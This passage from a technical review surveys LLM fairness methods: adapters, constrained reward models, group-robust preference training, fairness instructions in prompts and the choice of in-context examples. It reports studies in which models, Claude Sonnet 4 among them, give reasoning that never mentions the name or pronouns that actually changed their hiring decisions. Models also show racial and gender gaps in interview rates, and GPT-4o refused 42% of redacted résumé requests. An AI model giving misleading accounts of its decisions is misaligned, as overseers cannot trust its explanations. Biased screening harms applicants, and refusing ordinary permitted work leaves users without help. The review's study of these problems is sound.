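*Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Adaptation Under Demographic Privacy Constraints* (2025) trains a separate adapter to predict a person's sensitive attribute, for settings where organisations can share only limited information. The developer can make the model unlearn how to predict the attribute before training it for the task, train the task adapter adversarially against the attribute adapter, or add a loss that keeps the two adapters orthogonal.

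*FairNet* (Zhou, Liu and Jiang, 2025) switches the adapter on only for some cases. A small detector uses the model's activations to estimate whether a case belongs to the minority group, and the adapter is active if the estimate exceeds a threshold. The adapter is trained to bring the activations of minority and majority cases with the same true label closer together, which should reduce violations of equalized odds.

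Suppose a minority makes up 20% of cases, and the original model is right about 90% of the majority and 70% of the minority. With the adapter always on, those figures would be 85% and 80%. If the detector finds 80% of minority cases and wrongly flags 10% of the others, accuracy becomes 89.5% for the majority and 78% for the minority, and overall accuracy rises from 86% to 87.2%. Zhou and colleagues derive their guarantee from this arithmetic, and report higher accuracy for the worst-served group on image and language benchmarks with no loss of overall accuracy. But the arithmetic assumes the adapter is as accurate on the cases the detector flags as on the rest of the group. The minority cases the detector misses may be those most like the majority, and they may need the correction least or respond to it differently.

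### Two medical experiments

Two medical studies of vision-language models report detailed results for adapters trained with a fairness penalty. In *Fairness-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Medical Glaucoma Diagnosis*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an adapter with about 20 million parameters to detect glaucoma from photographs of the eye. Their penalty is the difference in accuracy between the most and least accurately diagnosed ethnic groups. For training, they replaced accuracy with the average probability the model assigns to the true diagnosis.

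The gap seems to vary erratically with λ. It was 3.80 percentage points without the penalty, 2.10 at λ = 0.1, 6.04 at λ = 0.5 and 2.01 at λ = 1. Gu and colleagues attribute the jump at 0.5 to over-optimisation for the Hispanic minority, but the small size of the groups is a simpler explanation. The accuracies correspond to 76 Hispanic patients and 108 of unknown ethnicity in the test set. At λ = 0.5, the model diagnosed one more Hispanic patient correctly than it did without the penalty, and one fewer patient of unknown ethnicity, which accounts for the whole increase from 3.80 to 6.04.

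Their headline result, a 69% reduction of the gap from 3.80 to 1.17, is equally fragile. It came from giving more weight to examples from rare groups, without the penalty. The model made two fewer correct diagnoses among Hispanic patients, previously the group with the highest accuracy. All the trained versions were right only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% before training, and the researchers ran each once.

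The small batches may also have weakened the penalty. Gu and colleagues processed two images at a time, and about 82% of random pairs would come from a single ethnic group. If the penalty was computed within each pair, most batches had no second group to compare. Large language models use so much memory that developers may be unable to use batches of 256, as the MinDiff experiment on Adult did.

Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *FairLLaVA*, avoid a direct comparison of groups. Their model writes reports on chest X-rays, and a small classifier learns to predict the patient's age group, race and gender from its activations. The penalty on the adapter is

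average log P(own group | own activations) − average log P(own group | another patient's activations)

If the activations contain no information about the group, the two averages are equal and the penalty is zero. This method is close to the adversarial training of Zhang and colleagues, except that the adversary's input is the model's activations instead of its final score.

To measure the effect of each attribute, Bhosale and colleagues compared patients who were alike in the other two, for example age groups of the same race and gender. They scored the reports out of 100 for how well they agreed with radiologists' reports on findings and anatomy. Compared with LLaVA-Rad, an existing model for the same task, their method substantially reduced the gap between age groups, from 10.4 to 7.3 points. The reductions were small between races (3.6 to 3.3) and genders (1.2 to 1.1). These gaps measure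 text quality, so they don't show how the method would affect approval rates or error rates in a decision.

### Constraints on a reward model

Unlike the developers discussed so far, the maker of a general-purpose model does not know what task it will be used for, which is one reason why fairness regularisation is hard to apply before release. But makers usually train their models on people's preferences, and that stage has both labels and a loss.

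Annotators compare two answers to the same prompt. A reward model, usually a language model with an output that is a single number, learns to give the preferred answer a higher reward r:

P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

The maker then trains the language model, now called the policy, to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A second term in the training objective, with weight β, penalises divergence from the original model. If the reward model predicts some groups' preferences badly, the policy learns from less accurate rewards on those groups' prompts.

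Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, apply the classical constraints here. They treat each comparison as a yes-or-no classification, which the reward model gets right if it ranks the preferred answer higher. Let p be the probability it gives to the preferred answer. The researchers offer three constraints on p. They borrow the names of established criteria, but the meanings change:

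- Demographic parity requires the average p to be equal across groups. Every pair has a preferred answer, so a high p means that the reward model agrees with the annotator. The constraint therefore equalises accuracy, not the rate of any favourable outcome.
- Equalized odds requires the average p to be equal among the pairs that the reward model ranks correctly, and again among those it ranks wrongly. The usual criterion separates cases by their true label.
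- Counterfactual fairness requires the average p to be equal among people who share another attribute that may legitimately matter, such as age. It compares different people and changes nobody's group, so it is unlike the counterfactual test.

The training problem is a Lagrangian, a loss in which each constraint has its own multiplier λ:

minimise over the reward model, maximise over λ ≥ 0: preference loss + λ × (gap − permitted gap)

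As in the method of Agarwal and colleagues, the algorithm alternates between training the model and updating the multipliers.

Choi and colleagues use the average of p as a trainable substitute for the share of correct rankings, and state that it gives an upper bound on the true violation. That isn't true in general, because comparing averages can miss a disparity, as it can in a toxicity classifier. Suppose p is 0.6 in both of group 0's pairs, and 0.9 and 0.3 in group 1's. Both averages are 0.6, but the model ranks both of group 0's pairs correctly and only one of group 1's.

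The number of comparisons also becomes a problem when there are many groups. Three categories of gender and three of employment status make nine groups and 36 pairs. Choi and colleagues compare every other group with one reference group, which takes only eight comparisons but sets a looser limit on the differences between those other groups. If each may differ from the reference by up to 0.05, two of them may differ from each other by up to 0.10.

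### What the certificate covers

The paper provides a certificate, a bound on how far the trained reward model can exceed the permitted gap on new data. The bound has three parts. One comes from stopping each round of training before the loss is at its minimum. Another shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds. The last depends on the size n of the smallest group:

√(log(1/δ) / n)

Here δ is the probability that the bound fails. At δ = 0.05, ignoring a constant that the paper does not specify, the last part of the bound is 0.17 for a group with 100 comparisons and 0.017 for one with 10,000. More computing power reduces the first two parts, but only more data from the smallest group reduces the last one.

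The algorithm returns the average of the parameters from all rounds. The proof that this average satisfies the constraints relies on convexity, so it does not hold when the reward model is a neural network. Averaging the parameters of two good networks can produce a bad one. Agarwal and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping all the classifiers and picking one at random for each decision.

### From a fair reward to a fair decision

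Choi and colleagues also present a theorem that a policy trained on the constrained reward should be at least as fair as one trained on an unconstrained reward, apart from a small allowance, if both use the same starting model and the same β. Their proof does not establish this, because the fairness violations in the reward model and in the policy can measure different things. They argue that larger differences in reward produce larger differences in the policy's probabilities, and conclude that a smaller violation in the reward model must therefore produce a smaller violation in the policy.

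Suppose prejudiced annotators compare two answers, "invite" and "decline", for equally qualified job applicants. They prefer "invite" for every man and "decline" for every woman. After training, the policy gives whichever answer has the higher reward.

| | Unconstrained reward model | Constrained reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with annotators about men | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement with annotators about women | 60% | 90% |
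| Men invited | 90% | 90% |
| Women invited | 40% | 10% |

The constrained reward model predicts preferences equally accurately across groups, but the policy trained on it is much worse for women because the constraint made the reward model better at reproducing the annotators' prejudice. The same constraint could help where the annotators' preferences are fair and the reward model has too little data about one group.

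A further result limits how much fine-tuning can increase unfairness. The fine-tuned model's fairness violation is at most the original model's violation plus √(2 × KL), where KL is the KL divergence between the two models. A divergence of 0.02 allows an increase of 0.2. A divergence of 0.5 allows an increase of 1, the largest gap possible, so the bound gives no useful guarantee when training has changed the model substantially.

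### The language-model results

Choi and colleagues trained reward models on PRISM, a collection of preferences with demographic details of the people who expressed them. They evaluated three small models on BBQ, a set of questions about people from different groups. In the ambiguous questions, the text gives no evidence for either person, and the right answer is that nobody can tell. The bias score measures how far the answers lean towards stereotypes, and 0 means no lean. These are the results for the ambiguous questions with the demographic parity constraint:

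| Model | Bias score, original model | Bias score, constrained reward | Accuracy, original model | Accuracy, constrained reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 14.73 | 6.81 | 63.9% | 63.2% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 11.91 | 9.15 | 42.1% | 46.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 11.44 | 9.11 | 59.0% | 59.2% |

The bias scores fell for all three models with little or no loss of accuracy. But the comparison is with the original models, not with a reward model trained on the same preferences without the constraint, so some of the improvement may come from the preference training itself. The constraint also applies to groups of people who expressed the preferences in PRISM, while BBQ measures bias towards the people described in its questions.

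For these results, the reward model chose directly among the multiple-choice answers. In another test, it picked the least toxic of ten generated texts, which reduced a toxicity score by 54% to 81% for Gemma, depending on the constraint, but by less than 10% for the other two models. Neither test trains a policy on the reward, so neither shows that a fairer reward model produces a fairer policy.

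The paper's experiment closest to a conventional decision predicts employment from census records. The demographic parity constraint reduced the demographic parity gap between groups from 0.037 to 0.007, and accuracy was 0.889, compared with 0.877 without the constraint. As on Adult, the constraint improved the measure it targeted but not another, in this case the equalized odds gap, which stayed at 0.11.

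### Group gaps in existing reward models

Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, tested whether existing reward models treat groups equally. They used academic disciplines, such as physics and economics, as the groups because they needed expert texts whose quality they could assume to be equal. They collected 2,000 paper abstracts from each of eight disciplines and had eight reward models score each one as the response to a request for an abstract of a paper with that title.

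For every reward model, average rewards differed significantly between disciplines in at least 23 of the 28 pairs. To compare models, Song and colleagues divided the largest difference between two disciplines by the average reward. The result ranged from about 10% for ArmoRM to 263% for Tulu 2.5. The two models that ranked highest on a general benchmark had the smallest percentages, so the researchers conclude that better reward models are also fairer.

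These percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of a reward is arbitrary. If two disciplines average 2 and 3, the difference is 40% of the mean. Adding 10 to every reward does not change any preferences, but the difference is then 8% of the mean. One model has a negative percentage. The Nemotron model had the second-smallest percentage but the second-strongest statistical evidence of differences between disciplines.

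A gap in average reward between different prompts may not affect the final model. Training compares answers to the same prompt, so if a reward model gives every answer to an economics prompt one point less, the ranking of those answers stays the same. The missing point cancels out in the standard formula for the best policy. A difference matters only if it changes which answer scores higher, and comparing averages across different prompts can't detect that.

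### Training for the worst-served group

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, change the goal of preference training instead of constraining it. They build on direct preference optimisation, which skips the reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a large group with common preferences counts for more than a small group with different ones. Their method minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest:

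minimise over the policy: max over groups g of loss(g)

They abbreviate the method as GRPO, the same abbreviation as for group relative policy optimisation, an unrelated training method.

The algorithm gives each group a weight and raises it according to the group's loss. Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5 and have losses of 0.4 and 0.8. With a step size of 1, the algorithm multiplies the weights by exp(0.4) and exp(0.8) and rescales them to sum to 1, which gives 0.40 and 0.60. The next update to the model then depends more on the second group. The losses accumulate over the rounds, so a group whose loss stays higher than the others' keeps gaining weight. A separate factor compensates for differences in group size.

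Unlike a disparity penalty, the worst-group objective never rewards a model for doing worse on the better-served group. Much of the equality in the adversarial training on Adult and in the glaucoma study came from doing worse on that group. If one model has a loss of 0.5 for both groups and another has losses of 0.30 and 0.45, a strong enough penalty on the gap favours the first, although both groups are worse off with it. The worst-group objective favours the second.

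Ramesh and colleagues tested the method on survey data about global opinions. They report that it significantly improved results for the worst-served groups and left smaller differences in loss between groups than ordinary training did. They warn that focusing on the worst group can be too conservative and reduce average performance, and they explore a compromise between the two objectives.

For hiring or lending decisions, the method has the same limitation as the constrained reward model, because its loss measures how well the model predicts each group's preferences. It also adds the group to the prompt so that the model can answer each group differently, which suits questions about opinions, where people in two countries may want different answers. An employer who screened applicants this way would tell the model each applicant's group, and the objective would not require the model to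 invite the groups to interview at equal rates.

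## Fairness instructions in the prompt

A fairness instruction is text that the deployer adds to the prompt to make decisions fairer, with the same wording for every case. It can be used at every access level, including text only. Adding one requires no labels, training or knowledge of anyone's group, although the deployer must know at least people's groups to check whether it worked.

Most of the instructions that researchers have tested ask for one of three things.

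- **Ignore the attribute.** The model should decide as if it did not know the person's group. Cherepanova and colleagues tried "Ignore sex completely when making predictions".
- **Obey the law.** The prompt warns that discrimination is illegal, and leaves the model to work out what the law requires.
- **Equalise the rates.** The model should give favourable decisions to both groups equally often. A variant names a direction, for example that women should receive the positive label slightly more often than men.

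The general request to be "as fair as possible" does not specify which of these meanings of fairness is intended, and it had little or no effect on PaLM 2's false positives.

### One case and no population

With a fixed model and a fixed instruction, the decision can depend only on the case in the prompt. Write f(x, a) for the probability of a favourable decision, where a is the person's group and x is everything else in the record. The counterfactual test requires

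f(x, 0) = f(x, 1) for every x

A model can meet this requirement one case at a time because the prompt contains everything needed, though the model may fail to follow the instruction.

Demographic parity requires something else:

average of f(x, 0) over group 0 = average of f(x, 1) over group 1

These averages depend on how common each kind of case is in each group, and a prompt with a single case does not contain that information.

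Suppose a bank approves every applicant whose estimated chance of repaying is at least 0.5, and 35% of men meet that threshold at each of its two branches. At the first branch, 23% of women meet it and another 12% fall between 0.4 and 0.5, so the bank can equalise approval rates by lowering the threshold for women to 0.4. At the second branch, 35% of women already meet it, so the threshold should stay at 0.5. A woman with an estimate of 0.45 should then be approved at the first branch and rejected at the second. The prompt is identical at both branches, so the model gives the same answer, which is wrong at one of them.

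No wording of the prompt avoids this, because a useful classifier that satisfies parity in one population can violate it in another, as in the earlier example of the two cities.

Equal opportunity and equalized odds also compare averages, but a model that makes no errors satisfies both in any population. An instruction that makes the model more accurate can therefore narrow gaps in error rates without any information about the population. It cannot narrow demographic parity gaps in this way when base rates differ.

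The variant that specifies a direction can equalise the rates if it happens to shift them by the right amount. But it makes the decision depend on sex, so it fails the counterfactual test. An instruction to ignore sex can pass that test, but it leaves in place any gap that comes from occupation or working hours.

### What would weaken the argument

The deployer could include the model's current approval rates in the prompt, for example 23% for women and 35% for men. These rates show the direction and size of the gap, but not how many women are just below the threshold, which the model would need to determine how lenient to be. The gap could still shrink over several rounds if the deployer measured the rates again and updated the prompt each time.

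A model may also have learned something about the population in training. Its training text probably included the fact that American women earn less than men on average, and the model could correct for this when predicting incomes. The correction would be right only if the deployer's applicants resembled the people in that text. The deployer can also give the model information about the population by showing it many cases at once, which a later section covers.

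The argument also does not apply when the two groups differ only in the sign of membership. In most hiring experiments, researchers submit each résumé under several names, so every group has the same qualifications. Both groups' averages are then taken over the same résumés, and a model that passes the counterfactual test gives equal rates. These experiments are the easiest setting for an instruction to ignore the attribute, and the missing population cannot explain a failure there. An instruction that succeeds in them may still leave a large gap among real applicants.

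### Early success on short cases

The most encouraging results come from *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023), which tested Anthropic's Claude 2.0 on 70 decision scenarios, such as loans, visas and job offers. The researchers gave the model paragraph-long descriptions of people and varied only age, race and gender. Their discrimination score is the log odds of a Yes for a given person minus the log odds for a 60-year-old white man. If he has a 50% chance of a Yes, a score of 1 means the other person has a 73% chance.

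Without an instruction, Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and disfavoured people over 60. Two instructions worked particularly well. One stated that the law forbids considering protected characteristics. The other explained that the profile contained them only because of a technical quirk, and asked the model to decide as if they had been redacted. With either instruction, the average score was about 0.15, which would raise a 50% chance to 54%.

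The decisions still correlated with the original ones at about 0.92, which suggests that the instructions did not distort them much. But correlation cannot detect a general change in leniency. If an instruction lowered everyone's chance of a favorable decision by 20 percentage points, the correlation would still be 1. Accuracy could not be checked either, because the decisions had no correct answers.

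Tamkin and colleagues noted that people might give a model longer documents, such as résumés, which could change the results. The discrimination score varied about as much across writing styles as across instructions.

### Small models that accept or reject everyone

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, tried similar sentences on two small models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B. In their admissions task, a fictional applicant has a grade average, some extracurricular activities, some strong recommendation letters and a name that suggests a race. The researchers compared the decisions for the same qualifications under Asian, Black, Latino and White names:

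BiasScore = 100 × average standard deviation of the four decisions

An acceptance counts as 1 and a rejection as 0. A profile contributes 0 to the score if all four names get the same answer, 43.3 if one name gets a different answer from the other three, and 50 if the names split two and two. Gemma's score without an instruction was 13.54, so the name changed the decision for 27% to 31% of profiles.

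The acceptance rates in this table follow from the changes that Nguyen and Tan report:

| Added instruction | Gemma BiasScore | Gemma accepts | LLaMA BiasScore | LLaMA accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.54 | 55% | 14.20 | 52% |
| Do not discriminate | 19.60 | 30% | 0.87 | 99% |
| Do not discriminate, as it is illegal and unethical | 23.07 | 42% | 0.05 | Over 99% |
| Affirmative action should have no bearing | 0.00 | 0% | 16.52 | 80% |
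| It is very important that demographics have no influence | 5.49 | 4% | 0.00 | 100% |

Two of the four instructions made Gemma more biased, and one made it reject everyone. LLaMA instead accepted almost everyone under three of the four. A model that gives everyone the same answer has a BiasScore of zero, so the low scores do not mean that the instructions worked.

Even Gemma's score of 5.49 is misleading. At an acceptance rate of 3.8%, the highest possible score is about 6.5, reached only if every accepted profile is accepted under just one of the four names. Gemma's score was close to that maximum, so the name mattered greatly for the few profiles Gemma still accepted.

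The hiring task gave similar results. Gemma's score rose from 8.55 to above 20 with either of the first two instructions, and the model rejected everyone with the others. These models are very small by present standards, so the results are weak evidence of how a large model would respond. They do show why a deployer should check the acceptance rate as well as the gap. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) found a similar side effect in models from 2023 and 2024. Adding a sentence about diversity and fairness to the prompt did not reliably reduce gender bias, and asking for reasons made the models up to 40% less likely to hire anyone.

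### Company details and selective hiring

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested larger models on real résumés from information technology workers. They changed the name and pronouns to suggest a Black or White, male or female candidate, and asked whether to offer an interview. Every prompt contained one of four instructions:

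- a short reminder that discrimination is illegal
- a longer warning from Tamkin and colleagues, which rules out favouring disadvantaged groups as well as disfavouring them
- a request to check the assessment for hidden assumptions
- a long statement on equal opportunity, which also warns against favouring candidates of any race

In a simple prompt, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero. The researchers then added the name of a company, the location of the job and text about the company's culture from its careers page. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose Black candidates than White ones once the prompt described a job at Meta:

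| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o | Mistral Small 24B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal reminder | 11.3 | 6.2 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| Longer warning | 7.1 | 10.8 | 7.1 | 4.1 |
| Hidden assumptions | 7.5 | 5.4 | 9.6 | 14.9 |
| Long statement | 9.6 | 11.3 | 8.3 | 13.0 |
| Average, Meta prompt | 8.9 | 8.4 | 6.6 | 11.6 |
| Average, simple prompt | 1.1 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.0 |

No instruction was best for every model. The legal reminder nearly closed GPT-4o's gap but left Claude with its largest gap. Each figure comes from only 220 to 240 pairs of decisions, so differences of a few points between instructions may be due to chance. The averages, which are more reliable, rose for all four models.

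Women also received more interviews than men in most conditions. Meta's careers page mentions diversity, which might have encouraged the models to favour these groups, so Karvonen and Marks deleted those passages. The gaps remained about the same size, and they also appeared with text from General Motors and Palantir.

Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer largely removed the racial gap in the Meta prompt. The gap returned when the prompt also asked the model to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%. When so few candidates are accepted, a gap in percentage points can understate the disparity. In this setting, GPT-4o chose 12.6% of Black candidates and 6.3% of White ones when asked to check for hidden assumptions. The gap is only 6.3 points, but the ratio is 0.5, far below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule.

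Every condition that Karvonen and Marks report includes an instruction. Their results therefore show that instructions failed to prevent a gap, but not whether they reduced it, widened it or had no effect.

### Reasons that never mention race

A deployer could detect racial bias by reading a model's reasoning if the model said it had favoured a candidate because of race. Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning for words about race and gender and also had GPT-4o review it. They found no mention of either as a factor, even in conditions with a clear gap in interview rates.

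They also examined Claude Sonnet 4 with its built-in reasoning switched on, in a setting where it chose Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 résumés, the decision changed with the name or pronouns, but the model never acknowledged this in its reasoning. In one example, it accepted a résumé under the name "Tamika Williams" and rejected the same résumé under "Todd Baker". Both times it listed a military background and poor presentation as weaknesses. It judged that Williams's experience and leadership outweighed them, but rejected Baker because of them.

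Each explanation sounds reasonable on its own, and the inconsistency is visible only when the two are side by side. To find out whether an instruction worked, a deployer must therefore compare decisions rather than read explanations. Asking for an explanation may not make the decisions fairer either. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised résumés and found that asking for one tended to increase bias, though the effect varied between models and its direction was not statistically significant.

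### Tests on newer models

Newer models often have only a small gap between groups before any fairness instruction is added, which leaves little for an instruction to remove. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) compared 14 models, without a fairness instruction, on 24,024 pairs of fictional candidates for real American jobs. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, chose White candidates 2.12 percentage points more often. Every later model either showed no significant racial gap or favoured Black candidates, by at most 3.01 points. GPT-5.4-mini had no significant gap by race or gender. An instruction to protect Black applicants would widen the gap in the several models that already favour them.

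These prompts named the company and the location but did not describe the company's culture or ask the model to be highly selective. The small gaps therefore do not conflict with the gaps Karvonen and Marks found, and they do not guarantee that gaps would stay small with a longer prompt.

Signs of group membership can also strongly affect newer models' answers in other tasks. *RupeeBias* (Nair, Talaviya and colleagues, 2026) asked nine models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, for advice on pay and prices in India. Prompts that differed only in a detail such as caste, religion or gender produced figures that differed by 20.2% on average, about the gap between salaries of 900,000 and 1.1 million rupees. The average doesn't account for the direction of each difference, so it also includes variation that favours no group consistently.

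Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tested a fairness instruction on five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. They submitted 60 Japanese-format résumés under 12 male and 12 female names, and the models scored each candidate from 1 to 10. The instruction, in Japanese, told the model to disregard name and gender completely and not to infer gender from the name.

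Candidates with female names scored 0.162 points higher without the instruction and 0.137 points higher with it. In the main statistical analysis, the instruction reduced the gap by an estimated 0.023 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a reduction of 0.068 to an increase of 0.021. The instruction did not remove the gap, but it may have reduced it by as much as two-fifths. Hoffstedde and colleagues tested only one wording and acknowledge that another might work better.

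Replacing the names with a placeholder removed nearly all of the gap. This was almost inevitable, because the male and female versions differed only in the name. Real résumés contain other demographic clues. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from theirs and added membership of a college's alumni network. Despite the instructions, Mistral chose candidates from two historically Black colleges up to 13.1 percentage points more often than those from two mostly white ones. Redaction also caused a practical problem for Hoffstedde and colleagues, because GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests that contained the placeholder.

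Instructions also had a limited effect when models assessed call-centre workers. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) tested 18 models on 3,000 real transcripts. Changing details such as the worker's name, past ratings or level of politeness reversed between 5.4% and 13.0% of the yes-or-no judgements, depending on the model. Explicit fairness instructions made the judgements only modestly more consistent.

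Fairness instructions therefore remain unreliable even in better models. The newer studies found only small improvements, though not the collapse that Nguyen and Tan saw in small models.

### Searching for an instruction with measured rates

Cherepanova and colleagues first tried instructions of their own on Adult. These improved demographic parity for some models, but none worked consistently for all. They then automated the search:

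1. A language model receives a request for a one-sentence instruction that will improve demographic parity. This is the same model that makes the predictions.
2. The request includes the fairest earlier instruction and two random earlier ones, with the parity ratio and the rates for women and men that each produced.
3. The researchers add the new sentence to the task description, run the predictions and measure the rates again.
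4. The results feed into the next request, for 100 rounds in total.

The model still sees only one record when it decides, but the search uses rates from the whole population to select the instruction it receives. The instruction can therefore include a correction that suits that population. For Mistral 7B on ACS Income, an instruction to give women the positive label with a probability 3% higher than for men produced a parity ratio of 0.98. With 1% instead of 3%, the ratio was 0.86.

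From the 100 rounds, the researchers chose an instruction by the same standard as for soft prompts, a parity ratio of at least 0.9 and the best accuracy on the few labelled examples. These are the results on two of the four datasets:

| Dataset and model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Parity ratio before | Parity ratio after | Equalized odds ratio before | Equalized odds ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
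| Adult, Llama 8B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Adult, Mistral 7B | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| Adult, Mixtral 8x7B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| ACS Coverage, Llama 8B | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| ACS Coverage, Mistral 7B | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.26 | 0.88 |
| ACS Coverage, Mixtral 8x7B | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

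Across all four datasets, 11 of the 12 combinations reached a parity ratio of at least 0.9, and accuracy never fell by more than five percentage points. The exception was Mistral on Adult, which reached only 0.55 in 100 rounds.

The search can improve one fairness measure while worsening another. With Llama on Adult, parity improved with no loss of accuracy, but the equalized odds ratio fell from 0.90 to 0.79. Far more men than women in Adult have high incomes, so a model that predicts high incomes equally often for both will tend to make different errors for each. The search had no information about those errors, so it could not correct them. Cherepanova and colleagues suggest including another fairness measure in the request when true labels are available.

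As with the soft prompts, choosing instructions by their test-set ratios probably inflates the reported parity. Suppose ten instructions each have a true ratio of 0.85, and chance moves each measured ratio up or down by about 0.05. One or two will probably measure above 0.9, and the search will keep those. Measuring the chosen instructions again on a second sample would have given a more reliable estimate, and that sample would not have needed income labels.

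### Why a particular sentence works

The search produces readable instructions, but a reader cannot tell from the wording how well they will work. For Llama 8B on Adult, the fairest instruction was to balance the rates for women and men across marital statuses, which gave a ratio of 0.999. An instruction to balance them across education levels gave 0.673, worse than no instruction. For Mistral on ACS Coverage, calling sex a "neutral feature" gave 0.995, while calling it a "protected feature" gave 0.819.

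Asking directly for equal rates could also fail. Mistral's ratio on Adult fell from 0.36 with no instruction to 0.308 when it was instructed to predict with equal probability for males and females, regardless of other features. This fits the argument about populations, but the model also did not follow the instruction literally. If it had ignored every other feature, it would have given both sexes the same rate and been useless as a classifier.

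Some of the successful instructions are to favour women. One, for Llama on the German credit data, is to rate women as good risks at least 10% more often than men with the same type of job. Such an instruction is a group-aware rule, much like a lower threshold for women, and raises the same legal questions, which a later section covers. A deployer who automates the search for instructions should read the chosen one before using it.

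The search also takes many queries. Testing 100 instructions on 1,000 records requires 100,000 predictions, and a deployer would have to repeat the search for a new model or a different population of applicants.

### Mixing instructions

A deployer who already has several system prompts could instead select one of them or use a weighted mixture. *Equitable System-Prompt Selection via Constrained Mixed-Strategy GroupDRO* (2026) does this to improve results for the worst-served group while preserving average quality. The method targets the quality of the information people receive, but the same idea could apply to decision rates.

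Suppose one prompt approves 30% of men and 20% of women, while another approves 24% of men and 32% of women. If the deployer uses the first prompt for a random 44% of applicants and the second for the rest, the approval rate is about 27% for both groups. The deployer can adjust the disparity continuously by changing the share of applicants given each prompt, much like changing λ in fairness regularisation, whereas a single instruction offers no such control. The deployer must measure each prompt's approval rates to set the share, and two identical applicants may receive different decisions because they got different prompts.

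## Choosing the examples in the prompt

A deployer can also change a model's decisions by changing the demonstrations in the prompt. Demonstration selection means deciding how many examples to show, which groups they come from and which labels they have. It works at every access level, as a fairness instruction does, but it also requires a pool of cases with known groups and, usually, known true labels.

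### A training set of a few examples

In conventional machine learning, developers change the examples a model learns from by reweighting or resampling the training data. Reweighting gives each record the weight

P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

In reweighing, a record's weight is the number of records with its group and label that there would be if group and label were unrelated, divided by the actual number. Suppose a dataset of 1,000 people contains 400 women, 40 of them with a high income, and 600 men, 180 of them with a high income.

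| | Actual records | Records if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, high income | 40 | 88 | 2.20 |
| Women, low income | 360 | 312 | 0.87 |
| Men, high income | 180 | 132 | 0.73 |
| Men, low income | 420 | 468 | 1.11 |

In the weighted data, 22% of each sex have a high income. An error on a high-earning woman adds 2.2 times as much to the loss as in ordinary training, so the classifier is less likely to learn to treat being a woman as a sign of low income. Resampling has much the same effect if the developer copies or drops records in these proportions.

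Examples in a prompt have no training loss that could be weighted, so the deployer can only include an example or leave it out. The experiments below use only 4 to 50 examples, because longer prompts remain expensive, according to *Meta-Sel* (2026). With eight examples, replacing one man with a woman changes the share of women by 12.5 percentage points. The examples don't change the model's parameters, so what it learned about women and income in pretraining still affects its predictions and can work against the examples. However, the deployer can show different examples for every case, whereas a conventional classifier learns once from a single training set.

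Resampling has given mixed results even when developers do train a language model. In *Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML*, Liu, Gautam and colleagues (2023) resampled the COMPAS dataset to train two conventional classifiers and fine-tune GPT-3.5. They measured how much less often each model predicted that Black defendants would not reoffend. Copying records from the minority group narrowed this gap from 0.271 to 0.250 for a random forest and from 0.280 to 0.249 for a small neural network, but widened it from 0.193 to 0.212 for GPT-3.5. Dropping records from the majority group narrowed GPT-3.5's gap to 0.150 and hardly changed the other two. Most of these changes are no larger than the variation between runs. There was also little reason to expect a large effect from copying random members of a group, because it doesn't change the group's share of favourable labels.

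### Balanced sets and sets of women

*Strategic Demonstration Selection for Improved Fairness in LLM In-Context Learning* (Hu, Liu and Du, 2024) compared three ways of composing a set of eight examples from Adult. It used GPT-3.5-turbo and five random sets of each kind.

| Examples | Accuracy | Demographic parity ratio | Equalized odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.686 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| Half women, half with high incomes | 0.731 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
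| Only women, half with high incomes | 0.733 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Only women, all with the same label | 0.723 | 0.67 | 0.47 |

Any of the three was much better than no examples. Hu and colleagues also recommend prioritizing the minority group, which on Adult means women, but the evidence for that is weaker. They appear to have divided the standard deviation of the five runs by five instead of the square root of five, which makes the standard errors too small. Recomputed from the individual runs, the standard error of the parity ratio is about 0.018 for sets of women with balanced labels and 0.004 for balanced sets. The 0.03 difference between their parity ratios could therefore be chance.

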